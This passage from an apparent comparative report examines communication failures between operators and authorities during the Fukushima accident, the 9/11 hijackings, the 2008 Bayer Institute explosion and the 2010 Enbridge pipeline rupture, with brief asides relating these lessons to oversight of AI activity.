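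The last step, informing Kan himself, also went badly. At about 17:00 on the first day he asked NISA's director-general, Nobuaki Terasaka, where the plant's emergency generators were, and Terasaka could not say. Kan then asked TEPCO to send people who could explain. The company sent four people, led by senior executive Ichiro Takekuro, but they knew only in general terms what would happen if the batteries ran out. TEPCO had planned to report to NISA and had made no arrangements for keeping staff at the prime minister's office, so Takekuro's group relied on their own mobile phones. Kan and his ministers took most of the important decisions on other floors from the basement centre that was collecting the information. They learned from television that reactor 1's building had exploded at 15:36 on 12 March.

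Some of what the plant reported was wrong, so better communication lines would not have fixed everything. Reactor 1 had an isolation condenser, a device that cools a reactor without pumps by condensing its steam. Its valves had probably closed when the power failed. The Investigation Committee's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* lists signs that the plant's emergency team should have noticed, including a falling water level before 17:00 and high radiation near the reactor building by 17:50. At about 18:18 the control room crew began to suspect that the condenser was not working. They consulted the emergency team in another building, but explained the problem so vaguely that the team still believed the condenser was working. The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident similarly found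 that the crew's doubts never reached the team as the control room's shared view.

At 21:01 TEPCO sent the authorities a fax that listed the condenser as operating and warned that the water in reactor 2 might fall to the top of the fuel. Reactor 1 was in more immediate danger. The government received the fax promptly, but it was misleading.

### Venting, seawater and withdrawal

Ministers had too little information and began to suspect TEPCO of hesitating or hiding things. TEPCO's staff were taking advice from people who knew less than they did, and three disputes followed.

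The first dispute, over venting, began that night. Venting means letting steam and gas out of the containment vessel around a reactor so that the vessel does not burst, although this releases some radioactivity. At about midnight, Yoshida told workers to prepare to vent reactor 1, but the venting began only at about 14:00 on 12 March. From Tokyo this looked like deliberate delay. NISA's staff kept asking for progress reports, and TEPCO's employees in Tokyo could not give accurate ones, because even Yoshida had to wait for news from the workers. On the morning of 12 March, the government ordered TEPCO to vent, when workers at the plant were already trying to do so.

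Kan flew to the plant and met Yoshida at about 7:11. When his chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, warned that the trip might attract criticism, Kan replied that someone had to go because so little information was reaching his office. He later described the meeting as productive. The Investigation Committee found that the visit apparently did not delay the venting, but questioned whether the head of the government should have left his office when he could have sent someone else.

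At 17:55 that evening, Kaieda ordered TEPCO to inject seawater into reactor 1 because fresh water was scarce. Shortly after 18:00, Kan asked whether this could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, his official adviser, did not rule it out, so Kan asked for further study. Takekuro, who was in the room, telephoned Yoshida soon after 19:00 and pressed him to stop pumping while the prime minister's office considered the matter. Yoshida announced a halt over the video link, but he had quietly told his staff to keep pumping.

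Kan had only asked a question, but because he was prime minister, TEPCO treated it as an order to stop. The Investigation Committee blamed the experts present, none of whom told Kan that leaving the reactor dry was plainly the greater risk, and criticised TEPCO's managers for seeking a halt with so little thought. It also concluded that the government should leave such decisions to the operator unless the operator's response is inadequate. Yoshida had the knowledge to exercise stop authority, but people in Tokyo had made it unclear whether he still had that authority.

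The most bitter dispute was over the supposed withdrawal of staff. On the night of 14 March, as reactor 2 deteriorated, Yoshida feared for the safety of people at the plant and considered sending away everyone except those needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned Terasaka, Kaieda and Edano to seek approval but did not say clearly that anyone would stay. Terasaka understood that some of the workers would leave, but Kaieda and Edano thought all of them would.

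They and other officials debated the matter until about 3:00, unaware that the pressure in reactor 2 had been low enough for water to go in since about 1:00. Kan rejected a total withdrawal as soon as he heard of it. He summoned Shimizu, who told him at about 4:00, "That's not what we're thinking." One early question about how many people would remain might have cleared up the confusion, as one might have with the helicopter reading at Three Mile Island.

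Officials from the prime minister's office argued that a company president would not have personally telephoned ministers about a partial withdrawal. The Investigation Committee answered that Kan and Edano had reprimanded Shimizu a day or two earlier for being slow with information, which gave him a reason to call. It also studied recordings of TEPCO's video conferences. In some, staff discussed borrowing a fire engine and reconnecting the power on 16 March, which would make little sense if they were about to abandon the plant, but in another, an executive asked when "all the people" would leave. The committee could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a total withdrawal, and it never established exactly what Shimizu had told the two ministers.

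A separate inquiry by Japan's parliament rejected the claim that Kan had prevented TEPCO from abandoning the plant, and it was harsher about his office's interference in the work there. beSpacific's *Report* quotes its verdict that the accident was "manmade" and that its root causes lay in organisations and regulation rather than in the competence of individuals. The withdrawal dispute fits that verdict fairly well. Shimizu expressed himself badly, but ministers were relying on his telephone call because they had no better link to the plant.

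### The joint headquarters

At the same 4:00 meeting, Kan proposed that the government and TEPCO run a joint headquarters inside the company's head office. Shimizu agreed. At about 5:30, Kan arrived at the head office to announce the joint headquarters, with himself in charge and Kaieda and Shimizu as deputies.

Until then, information from a worker at the plant might have to pass through Yoshida's team, TEPCO's headquarters, the company's employees at NISA, NISA itself and the basement crisis centre before it reached a minister. At the joint headquarters, ministers and officials sat in the same building as TEPCO's engineers and used the video link to the plant, so they could hear Yoshida's reports when TEPCO did and ask about anything they did not understand. Kan had not planned this, since nobody in his group knew the link existed until they walked in and saw it.

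People from both sides told the Investigation Committee that communication became smoother. Part of the improvement came from three liaison staff whom TEPCO had already sent to the prime minister's office on 13 March, with fax machines and computers. Still, the committee judged that the joint headquarters had greatly narrowed the information gap.

The committee did not recommend the arrangement as a model, however, because other Japanese nuclear operators have their head offices far from Tokyo and a government handling a disaster needs more than the operator's information. The committee wanted officials to be able to get the same information without leaving government buildings. NISA could have done this from the first day by borrowing a video terminal from TEPCO, but it did not install any until 31 March.

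### The word "meltdown"

By 14 March TEPCO had estimated from radiation readings that 55% of the fuel assemblies in reactor 1 and 25% of those in reactor 3 were damaged. It gave damage figures to the authorities that day, but for about two months it described the reactors' condition only as "core damage".

In February 2016 TEPCO admitted that its manual at the time of the accident had required it to declare a meltdown once core damage exceeded 5%. The estimate for reactor 1 was 55%. A spokesman told The Japan Times (2016) that, under the manual, staff should have reported the meltdowns almost immediately. The Article 15 form that Yoshida used on the first afternoon also listed "core meltdown" among its event types.

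TEPCO had previously told investigators from Niigata prefecture, where it has another nuclear plant, that it had no basis for determining that a meltdown had occurred. According to VOA, it now explained that its officials had not known about the manual's definition. Later in 2016, a panel of three lawyers commissioned by TEPCO found that Shimizu had instructed his deputy not to use the word "meltdown" at news conferences, the South China Morning Post reported. According to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*, the panel said he had apparently acted under pressure from the prime minister's office, but it found no direct evidence of this. Kan denied giving any such instruction. Both explanations could be true, since Shimizu may have avoided an alarming word without knowing that his company had defined it.

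The authorities had the core damage percentages, so this was mainly a failure to inform the public. The missing word "meltdown" probably mattered to the authorities too, because a mayor or a minister might not know what 55% damage implied, as a specialist would.

### What Japan changed

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and moved nuclear regulation out of the industry ministry to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Cabinet Office describes a clearer division of work in the emergency headquarters, with the new authority primarily responsible for technical decisions and other ministries handling supplies and everything outside the plant under the prime minister's direction. A permanent office for nuclear disaster management, set up in October 2014, supports them. On paper, this addresses the seawater dispute, because the prime minister now has a designated body to answer technical questions.

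In one of the simpler repairs, TEPCO connected the backup batteries for the data links at its two other nuclear plants. NISA considered making such connections compulsory before it was abolished. After the meltdown findings, TEPCO reported in 2016 that it was taking measures to prevent a similar failure.

There is little direct evidence that the new system works better, because Japan has not had a comparable reactor accident since. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident looked at how the prime minister's office had handled later crises, including the Kumamoto earthquake, floods in western Japan and COVID-19. These crises can test whether ministers and officials now work together well, but they are a weaker test of the link that failed in 2011, because the government did not depend on one company's instruments to find out what was happening.

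## The hijacked flights of 11 September 2001

The Fukushima crisis lasted for days, which gave Kan time to replace a failed line of communication by moving into TEPCO's head office. On 11 September 2001, only 109 minutes passed between the first hijacking and the last crash. Al-Qaeda terrorists seized four American airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and flew a third into the Pentagon, near Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back.

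The operators were American Airlines and United Airlines. They dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The FAA had to notify the military, because only fighter aircraft could stop an airliner from outside. The longest delays that morning occurred within the government, between the FAA and the military.

### A procedure for slow hijackings

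*We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes the hijacking procedure in force at the time. A pilot would alert the controller by radio or by entering the code 7500 in the transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity. The controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would notify a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator could ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the centre would then seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. If the office approved, the order would go through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace, to one of its regional sectors. Counting the intermediate offices, the request and the order would be passed on about a dozen times before a fighter took off.

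Even then, the fighter pilot was to follow discreetly five miles behind, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue, but not intervene. Planners assumed the hijackers would want to survive, the aircraft would be easy to identify and there would be time for everyone to approve.

*The First 109 Minutes* (2011), an official Air Force history by Jones, describes how a man with a starter's pistol hijacked a Lufthansa flight from Germany in 1993 and diverted it to New York. Officers at the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) learned of the hijacking from a news broadcast, and the White House at first opposed sending fighters. More than six hours passed before a fighter was following the plane. The delay did no harm because the airliner had to cross an ocean and the hijacker surrendered after landing. NEADS staff practised for this kind of hijacking every week.

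All four flights hijacked on 11 September were in the NEADS area. NEADS had four fighters on alert, two at Otis on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia.

### Who knew what, and when

| | American 11 | United 175 | American 77 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 8:14 | 8:47 | 8:54 | 9:28 |
| Airline learned of or suspected a hijacking | 8:19 | 8:52 | 9:05–9:10 | 9:36 |
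| FAA suspected a hijacking | 8:25 | 8:53–8:55 | By 9:21, after first assuming a crash | 9:28–9:34 |
| Military heard | 8:38 | 9:03 | 9:34, but only that the plane was missing | 10:07 |
| Impact | 8:46:40 | 9:03:11 | 9:37:46 | 10:03:11 |
| Warning to the military | 9 minutes | Seconds at most | 4 minutes, without word of a hijacking | None |

Jones calculates how long the FAA took to tell the military once FAA staff believed that a flight was in distress: 13 minutes for American 11, 8 to 10 for United 175, 34 to 38 for American 77 and 33 for United 93. The FAA had more reason for alarm with each flight, yet it took longer to report the last two than the first two.

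### The call from American 11

At 8:19 Betty Ong, a flight attendant at the back of American 11, telephoned one of the airline's reservations offices, whose number crews often used. She reported that the cockpit was not answering and that someone had stabbed a passenger or crew member. She said, "I think we're getting hijacked." *Staff Report* (2004), a chronology by the 9/11 Commission's staff, shows how slowly her warning reached the government. A supervisor passed it to American's operations centre in Texas at 8:21. The manager there promised to contact air traffic control, but the airline first tried to message the cockpit and did not reach the FAA's Boston Center until 8:29.

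Boston's controllers already knew of the hijacking. Just before 8:25, a hijacker had tried to address the passengers but had broadcast to the controllers instead, apparently because he did not know how to use the radio. If the airline had called at 8:22, the controllers would have had an eyewitness account about three minutes before the broadcast. At 8:48, a manager at the FAA's New York Center was still passing on American's news of a stabbing, unaware that the plane had hit the North Tower two minutes earlier.

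The hijacker had also said, "We have some planes." The controller could not make out those words, so Boston's staff replayed the tape. The plural was the best clue that other crews were in danger, but the staff did not recognise it until about 9:03, 38 minutes after the transmission, as the second plane hit.

At 9:07 Boston Center asked the FAA's national traffic command centre in Herndon, Virginia, to tell pilots elsewhere to secure their cockpits. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Herndon acted. Several FAA officials considered such warnings the airlines' job, but American Airlines apparently sent none. At United, dispatcher Ed Ballinger began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. The puzzled captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28. A warning at 9:07 would have given that crew about 20 minutes to prepare.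 It might have done more good than any call to the military, because pilots could secure their cockpits without anyone's approval.

### Direct calls and the formal route

At 8:34 Boston Center's managers decided not to wait for FAA headquarters to request fighters. They called an FAA facility on Cape Cod and tried an air base in Atlantic City, unaware that it no longer kept fighters on alert. They reached NEADS at 8:37:52. Its commander, Colonel Robert Marr, ordered the Otis pilots to their aircraft and telephoned his superior, Major General Larry Arnold. Arnold recalled telling Marr to launch the fighters and adding, "we'll get authorities later". The fighters were in the air at 8:53.

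The formal route was much slower. FAA headquarters knew by 8:32 that American 11 had been hijacked, but nobody there asked the Pentagon for an escort. The Pentagon's command centre learned of the hijacking only when one of its officers called the FAA at about 9:00, more than 20 minutes after Boston had reached NEADS.

New York Center had more trouble with United 175. One controller was responsible for both that flight and the search for American 11, so he did not notice for about four minutes that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a supervisor told a manager that she thought the plane had been hijacked. The manager tried to tell the regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed. New York Center reached NEADS at 9:03, about when the plane hit.

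United had received its own warning at 8:52, when a flight attendant called a maintenance office in San Francisco to report that hijackers had killed both pilots. According to *Staff Report*, the office told United's operations centre in Chicago shortly before 9:00. The manager there at first thought the message was about the American Airlines plane.

The main failure with American 77 was that controllers did not recognise the hijacking. The hijackers turned off the transponder at 8:56, and for the next eight minutes a technical problem kept the plane off the screens at the FAA's Indianapolis Center. The controller there, who had heard nothing about what had happened in New York, concluded that the plane had crashed. When it reappeared, it was flying east towards Washington, but staff were searching to the west. Indianapolis reported the loss to a regional office at 9:09, and that office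 took 15 minutes to tell headquarters.

NEADS learned about American 77 by chance. At 9:21 Boston Center, which had accurately reported the first hijacking to NEADS, passed on a false report from FAA headquarters that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. NEADS launched the Langley fighters to meet it, then called the FAA's Washington Center at 9:34 to ask for news. A manager there mentioned that the FAA had also lost American 77. When that plane hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away, because a confusing flight plan had sent them out over the ocean.

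At 9:36 Cleveland Center, which was tracking United 93, asked Herndon whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. Herndon replied that people far higher up had to decide. When Herndon raised the question with headquarters at 9:49, an official there answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never asked the military for help. Cleveland's military liaison called NEADS at 10:07, four minutes after United 93 crashed.

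### Three conference calls

FAA headquarters, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30. The 9/11 Commission found that none of them included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department until at least 10:00.

The FAA's call began at about 9:20. An officer from the Pentagon's command centre listened only now and then because he thought the information was of little value. The FAA's own Air Force liaison joined only after the Pentagon was hit. The FAA later wrongly told the Commission that she had joined immediately after the first crash. Zinser (2006), then the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, traced this error in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*. The White House ran a video conference from 9:25, but nobody managing the Pentagon's response took part in its first hour.

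The Pentagon's own call opened at 9:29. The chair asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because nobody had connected the FAA. Operators then struggled with faulty equipment and could not find secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, after all four planes had crashed, but he had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

### The order to engage

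Only the president or the Secretary of Defense could authorise the military to shoot down an airliner. At 10:02 the Secret Service began warning the shelter beneath the White House, where Vice President Dick Cheney had taken refuge, that an aircraft was approaching Washington. The aircraft was United 93. The warnings were based on its projected path, so they continued after it had crashed.

Cheney authorised fighters to engage the aircraft between 10:10 and 10:15. He said that President George W. Bush had already approved this by telephone. The Commission found no document recording that call, but Bush confirmed the order in another call at 10:18. By then, a White House officer had begun relaying the order to the Pentagon.

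The order reached NEADS at 10:31 in a message on NORAD's internal chat system, at least 16 minutes after Cheney gave it. NEADS commanders were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should carry it out, and did not pass it on. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* notes that NEADS had told the pilots over Washington at about 10:10 that they did not have clearance to shoot. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had received the new order.

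The Secret Service had separately asked an Air National Guard unit outside Washington for help. Its fighters began taking off at 10:42, with orders that let the lead pilot decide whether to shoot. There is no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew about them that morning. Bypassing the chain of command had helped Boston Center, but here it put two groups of armed fighters over the same city under different rules of engagement.

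### Why earlier notice would not have been enough

If Boston Center had called NEADS at 8:25, as soon as its controller recognised the hijacking, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the Otis fighters would have taken off at about 8:40. They would have had to average roughly 1,400 miles an hour to reach New York before American 11 did, and then find an airliner without a working transponder. They would also have had no authority to fire on it.

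Earlier notice was most likely to have made a difference with United 93. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not intervened. NORAD officials insisted they would have shot it down. The Commission doubted this because NEADS would have had only 6 to 16 minutes after Cleveland's call to find the plane, get permission and relay the order to pilots. The pilots also did not know what they were looking for, and the lead Langley pilot suspected a Russian missile when he saw the Pentagon burning.

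If FAA headquarters had called at 9:34, NEADS would have had at least 39 minutes, which might have been enough to find the plane, and the Langley fighters were over Washington by about 10:00. The order actually reached NEADS 29 minutes after the White House shelter was first warned. With the same delay, it would have arrived at about 10:03, in time to be useful, but NEADS would still not have passed it to the pilots. Faster notification would have helped only if commanders and pilots had agreed beforehand on who could give such an order and how to carry it out. Proposals for pre-approved limits on AI activity also rely on agreement in advance.

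People who could act on their own authority did better. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at Herndon, stopped all takeoffs at 9:25 while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. At 9:42 he ordered every aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so without incident. On United 93, passengers learned of the New York attacks by phone and began their assault on the hijackers at 9:57.

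### The Domestic Events Network

After the attacks, the FAA set up the Domestic Events Network, a nationwide conference call that is always open. Zinser lists NORAD, NEADS, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA's own air traffic facilities among those that monitor it continuously. A facility that suspects a hijacking must report it directly on the call, so military officers can hear about it at the same time as FAA headquarters, and nobody has to look up a number or decide whom to invite.

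The FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties*, part of its rules for air traffic facilities, requires all the centres that control long-distance flights and every facility in the Washington area to join the line. Other facilities join for events such as presidential visits. The FAA records the line. Before the attacks, it could not record any calls at its Washington operations centre.

The network removes several of the delays of 11 September, but it depends on accurate reports. On 9 June 2004, the governor of Kentucky was flying to Washington for Ronald Reagan's funeral in a plane with a broken transponder. FAA staff mistakenly announced on the network that the transponder was sending a signal and that only its altitude reading had failed. They failed to recognise the plane when it appeared on radar without a transponder signal, and officials evacuated the Capitol. The FAA responded with refresher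 training for controllers and a stricter rule on transponders.

The rules around the network had flaws too. Zinser found in 2006 that four of the five older notification procedures were still in force alongside the new one, and recommended removing any that conflicted with or duplicated it. The FAA's *Domestic Events Network (DEN)*, a rule change that replaced a September 2009 notice, deleted a reference to the contiguous United States because the reference had left a "large gap" in the reporting of security incidents.

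A rarely used line can fail without anyone noticing. *A hotline between the Pentagon and DCA airport hasn't worked since 2022* (NPR, 2025) describes a separate line, which linked the Pentagon to Washington's Reagan National Airport. The FAA discovered the fault only after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. People on a permanently open conference call should notice a dead line much sooner.

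## A chemical explosion in 2008 and a pipeline rupture in 2010

Unlike nuclear plants and air traffic centres, most American factories and pipelines that handle dangerous substances have no standing line to the authorities. Their operators have a more general duty to telephone immediately when something escapes. That duty, in its present form, grew out of leaks at two Union Carbide plants.

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, where it spent about $5 million making the MIC unit safer. At 9:24 a.m. on 11 August 1985, a different unit at Institute leaked a cloud of other chemicals, and hospitals treated 134 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Leak Tied to Storing Gas in Steam Vessel* (1985) put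 the delay in alerting local authorities at 19 minutes or more. According to Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, the company called the county at 9:35, after 11 minutes, but its computer wrongly logged the call at 9:44.

That first call did not ask the county to protect anyone. The shift supervisor had used a computer model to predict where the cloud would go, but the model did not cover the leaked chemical, so he entered MIC instead. It predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, but the cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. A spokesman defended the company's caution about notifying by comparing a company that notifies too often to "the little boy who cries wolf". Five days after the leak, Union Carbide's chairman promised to sound the alarm first in future and apologise later if it proved unnecessary.

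### What "immediate" means

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. *More on EPCRA*, a page from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), traces the law to both leaks. It works alongside the Superfund law of 1980, which deals with hazardous substances more broadly. EPA's *Emergency Release Notifications* explains that each chemical on the government's lists has a reportable quantity, and that releasing that much within 24 hours triggers the duty to notify. Under the Superfund law, the person in charge must immediately call the National Response Center, a federal centre that takes spill reports and passes them to other agencies. Under the 1986 law, the operator must also immediately tell a state commission and a local emergency planning committee, and send them a written report later.

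Neither law defines "immediate". EPA's *Definition of Immediate for EPCRA and CERCLA Release Notification* cites the legislative history, which suggests that notification should ordinarily come within 15 minutes of when the person in charge knows of the release, and sooner where practicable. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, advises that the duty begins when staff know or should know of a release, even if they do not know how much has escaped. Knowingly failing to notify is a crime, according to EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation and Liability Act*.

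The words "should know" stop a company from gaining unlimited time by failing to look, although a court can apply them only afterwards.

### The explosion at Institute

By 2008 Bayer CropScience owned the Institute plant, the only one in the United States still storing and using large quantities of MIC. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed that year's explosion at the plant in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

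On the night of 28 August, staff were restarting a unit that made the insecticide methomyl. At about 10:25 p.m. an alarm warned of high pressure in a waste-treatment vessel, and the control room sent two workers to investigate. The vessel exploded at 10:33. One worker died at the scene and the other 41 days later. A tank that could hold some 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC) stood about 70 feet from the vessel. A steel mesh shield protected the tank from debris and fire.

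Members of the public reported the explosion to Metro 9-1-1, the county's emergency call centre, within about three minutes. Bayer took much longer to give the centre any useful information.

| Clock time | Event | Minutes after explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 p.m. | A dispatcher reaches the guard at the main gate, who says he has instructions not to give out information | 6 |
| 10:42 | The guard asks for an ambulance for a burned worker but will say nothing more | 9 |
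| About 11:00 | The fire chief of St Albans, across the river, asks what is in the approaching smoke | 27 |
| 11:15 | A Bayer representative suggests alerting the community but does not confirm which unit exploded | 42 |
| 11:19 | Metro 9-1-1 tells people near the plant to shelter indoors | 46 |
| 11:34 | The county extends the advice to about 40,000 residents | 61 |
| 12:34 a.m. | Bayer notifies the National Response Center | 121 |

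The guard was Bayer's official contact for the call centre, but he did not have the information the dispatchers were asking for, and managers had told him to pass on only what the company's incident commander approved. The incident commander, who was directing the response at the plant, had no direct contact with the county's emergency centre.

Some of the delay occurred because more than 2,700 calls overwhelmed Metro 9-1-1's telephone system that night. The guard said he had tried several times to call and found the line busy.

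At about 10:53 the dispatchers learned which unit was involved, and that the material was poisonous, through someone who knew a mechanic at the plant. This was 22 minutes before Bayer's representative called. Bayer then called back about every half hour until 1:43 a.m., but these calls gave the county little new information. The call log records much the same message each time, that the plant still had an emergency and was responding to it.

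### Sheltering from an unknown chemical

Bayer's incident commander told the chief of the Institute volunteer fire department, who was also a Bayer employee, that air monitoring showed the fire was consuming everything and that nobody needed to shelter. The monitors in the unit had been out of order since May, but the staff in Bayer's emergency centre did not know this. Two monitors at the plant's boundary were working, but they were more than 800 feet from the fire, not downwind of it, and unable to detect methomyl. The county sheriff noticed an acrid smell and moved his deputies further away.

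The St Albans fire chief told dispatchers that he would advise his town to shelter unless he got clear information about the cloud. The county's emergency director spent much of the first hour trying to reach Bayer's incident commander, then advised a much larger area to shelter. Both men waited too long for an answer, but they were right to treat the lack of one as a reason to act, because a few unnecessary hours indoors do little harm compared with breathing an unidentified poison.

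The CSB gives conflicting accounts of Bayer's own advice. In its narrative, the company recommended at 11:24 that dispatchers tell St Albans to shelter, but its findings state that Bayer's emergency centre never passed on the incident commander's recommendation. Between 11:40 and midnight, a Bayer environmental specialist reached the county's centre, phoned his colleagues and got the names of three chemicals. The county lifted the shelter advice at 2:05 a.m. Nobody could establish afterwards what had been in the smoke. Six firefighters and two railway workers reported symptoms of exposure, but none reported lasting effects.

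Metro 9-1-1 later adopted a rule that if a plant has not supplied timely, useful information within 15 minutes of the first call, the emergency director can call for people to shelter anyway. The first logged call that night came at 10:36, so under this rule the director could have acted at 10:51, 28 minutes before the first announcement and 43 minutes before the wider one.

The centre also wrote nine questions for dispatchers to ask chemical plants. The first five cover the caller's name and job, the location, a callback number and whether the plant wants help. A guard could answer these within a minute if managers allowed it. If the caller does not yet know which chemical is involved, the dispatcher stops after the first five and waits for the plant to call again. The other four cover the chemical, whether it has escaped and what the public should do.

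Bayer installed a dedicated telephone line between its emergency centre and Metro 9-1-1. Metro 9-1-1 also obtained contact details for mid-level staff at Bayer, DuPont and Dow who were authorised to speak to it during an emergency.

### A security law used against disclosure

Bayer then resisted public disclosure. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 restricts the release of information that could endanger transport security, and the plant received some materials by barge. In January 2009 a Bayer manager wrote to the Coast Guard, which enforces the law, suggesting they discuss how to explain the law to the CSB and "possibly discourage them from even seeking this information". In March the company told the CSB that many of the documents it had already handed over were sensitive, and asked for them back so it could mark each page.

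The CSB refused to return them, but had to postpone a public meeting. After consulting the Coast Guard, it concluded that Bayer's claim had no basis. The company's chief executive, William Buckner, admitted to a congressional committee in April that Bayer had acted partly to prevent a public debate about MIC. The CSB held its meeting a week later, and more than 250 people came.

In October 2009 Congress amended the security law so that nobody could use the label to hide a violation, prevent embarrassment or delay the release of information that did not need protection. A security exemption is still reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but Bayer's use of it shows why someone other than the company has to decide what qualifies.

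### The rupture at Marshall

The Canadian company Enbridge ran its Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. On 25 July 2010 the controller running the line began a planned ten-hour shutdown. At 5:58 p.m., during the last stage, the pipe tore open in a wetland near Marshall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), found that alarms appeared almost at once. Staff on three successive shifts saw evidence of the rupture but attributed it to other causes.

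| Clock time | Evidence | Staff's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:05 p.m. | Pressure collapses and a leak alarm appears | A bubble of vapour in the pipe, left by the shutdown |
| 4:12–4:57 a.m. | Leak alarms recur while the pumps run, and pressure just past Marshall stays almost at zero | The same bubble |
| About 5:00 | Oil is entering at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal has received only 71,062 gallons | The pipe is refilling |
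| 7:36–7:42 | More leak alarms follow a second restart | The same bubble |
| 10:16 | Records show a sharp pressure drop during the original shutdown | A computer or instrument fault |

Such bubbles do form in pipelines, usually where the ground rises or falls, and they can set off leak alarms. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, but staff had some reason for confusion because a nearby pumping station was out of service for an inspection and the first alarm had cleared by itself once the oil stopped moving. The supervisor leading the next shift said nobody had told him about that alarm, and Enbridge did not require a written handover.

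At 4:04 a.m. the new controller restarted the pumps. Enbridge's procedure gave controllers ten minutes to clear a suspected bubble before they had to shut down, but his supervisors relied on a draft procedure that allowed more time. He pumped for 59 minutes. Towards the end he told a colleague at the receiving terminal that the pipe either had drained or was leaking.

At 6:35 an on-call supervisor discussed the problem with the shift leader and the analyst responsible for the leak-detection software. The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable when there was a bubble in the line. This reasoning was circular, because the analyst used the supposed bubble to dismiss the system that could have shown there was a leak. The supervisor told them to try again, and the pumps ran from 7:20 to 7:52. If staff had kept to the ten-minute limit both times, the pumps would have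 run for 20 minutes instead of 91.

People near Marshall had noticed a smell the previous evening. At 9:25 p.m. a resident told the county's emergency dispatchers that it might be natural gas or crude oil. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that would probably have missed the oil unless held very close to it, and left at 10:54. When more residents called, dispatchers told them that firefighters had already investigated, and nobody reported the smell to Enbridge.

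At 10:16 the next morning, a shift leader asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because "We haven't had any phone calls", and said he was content for the control room to start the pumps a third time. By then, the county had been receiving such calls for almost 13 hours.

Seventeen hours and 19 minutes after the rupture, at 11:17, a gas company worker telephoned the control room to report oil in a creek. Staff began closing the valves by remote control a minute later. In its emergency plan for a worst-case spill, Enbridge had assumed that control room staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes.

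The NTSB estimated that 683,436 of the 843,444 gallons released, or 81%, entered the broken pipe during the two restarts. Without the restarts, the spill would still have been serious, at about 160,000 gallons. The oil spread into the Kalamazoo River, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to it.

Enbridge first called the National Response Center at about 1:09 p.m. and was put on hold. The company's supervisor called again at 1:23, waited again and reported the spill at 1:33, two hours and 16 minutes after the gas worker's call. The centre had notified 16 federal and state agencies by 1:49.

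### Silence and misunderstanding

Bayer knew at once that it had an emergency but did not tell the authorities what they needed to know, whereas Enbridge did not understand the data that should have revealed its emergency. The times of the federal notifications do not show this difference.

| | Institute | Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to recognition | Almost nothing | 1,039 minutes |
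| From recognition to federal notification | 121 minutes | 136 minutes |
| Total | 121 minutes | 1,175 minutes |

Both companies took far longer than 15 minutes to make the federal call after recognising the emergency, and by that measure they did about equally badly. But a faster federal call would have made little difference to the immediate danger in either case. The local dispatchers at Institute needed someone to tell them what was burning, while in the Marshall rupture the control room staff needed to keep the pumps off.

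The remedies differ too. A company that withholds information may respond to penalties, and officials can limit the harm by acting without that information, as Metro 9-1-1 is now allowed to do. Heavier penalties for late notification would probably have done little at Marshall, because the people making the decisions believed they had nothing to report. It would have helped to have a firm ten-minute limit, to send someone to look, and to have local dispatchers routinely call every pipeline company in the area when residents smelled oil. Of the two cases, Marshall is also more like OpenAI's missed early signals in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

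Both cases involved a mix of knowledge and ignorance. Bayer was ignorant about its own air monitors, and at least two Enbridge employees suspected a leak. The controller at the receiving terminal told investigators that he had raised his concerns with both shift leaders and the analyst, who dismissed them. Like the control room crew at Fukushima, the Enbridge employees suspected correctly but did not persuade anyone with the power to act.

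### Penalties and new rules

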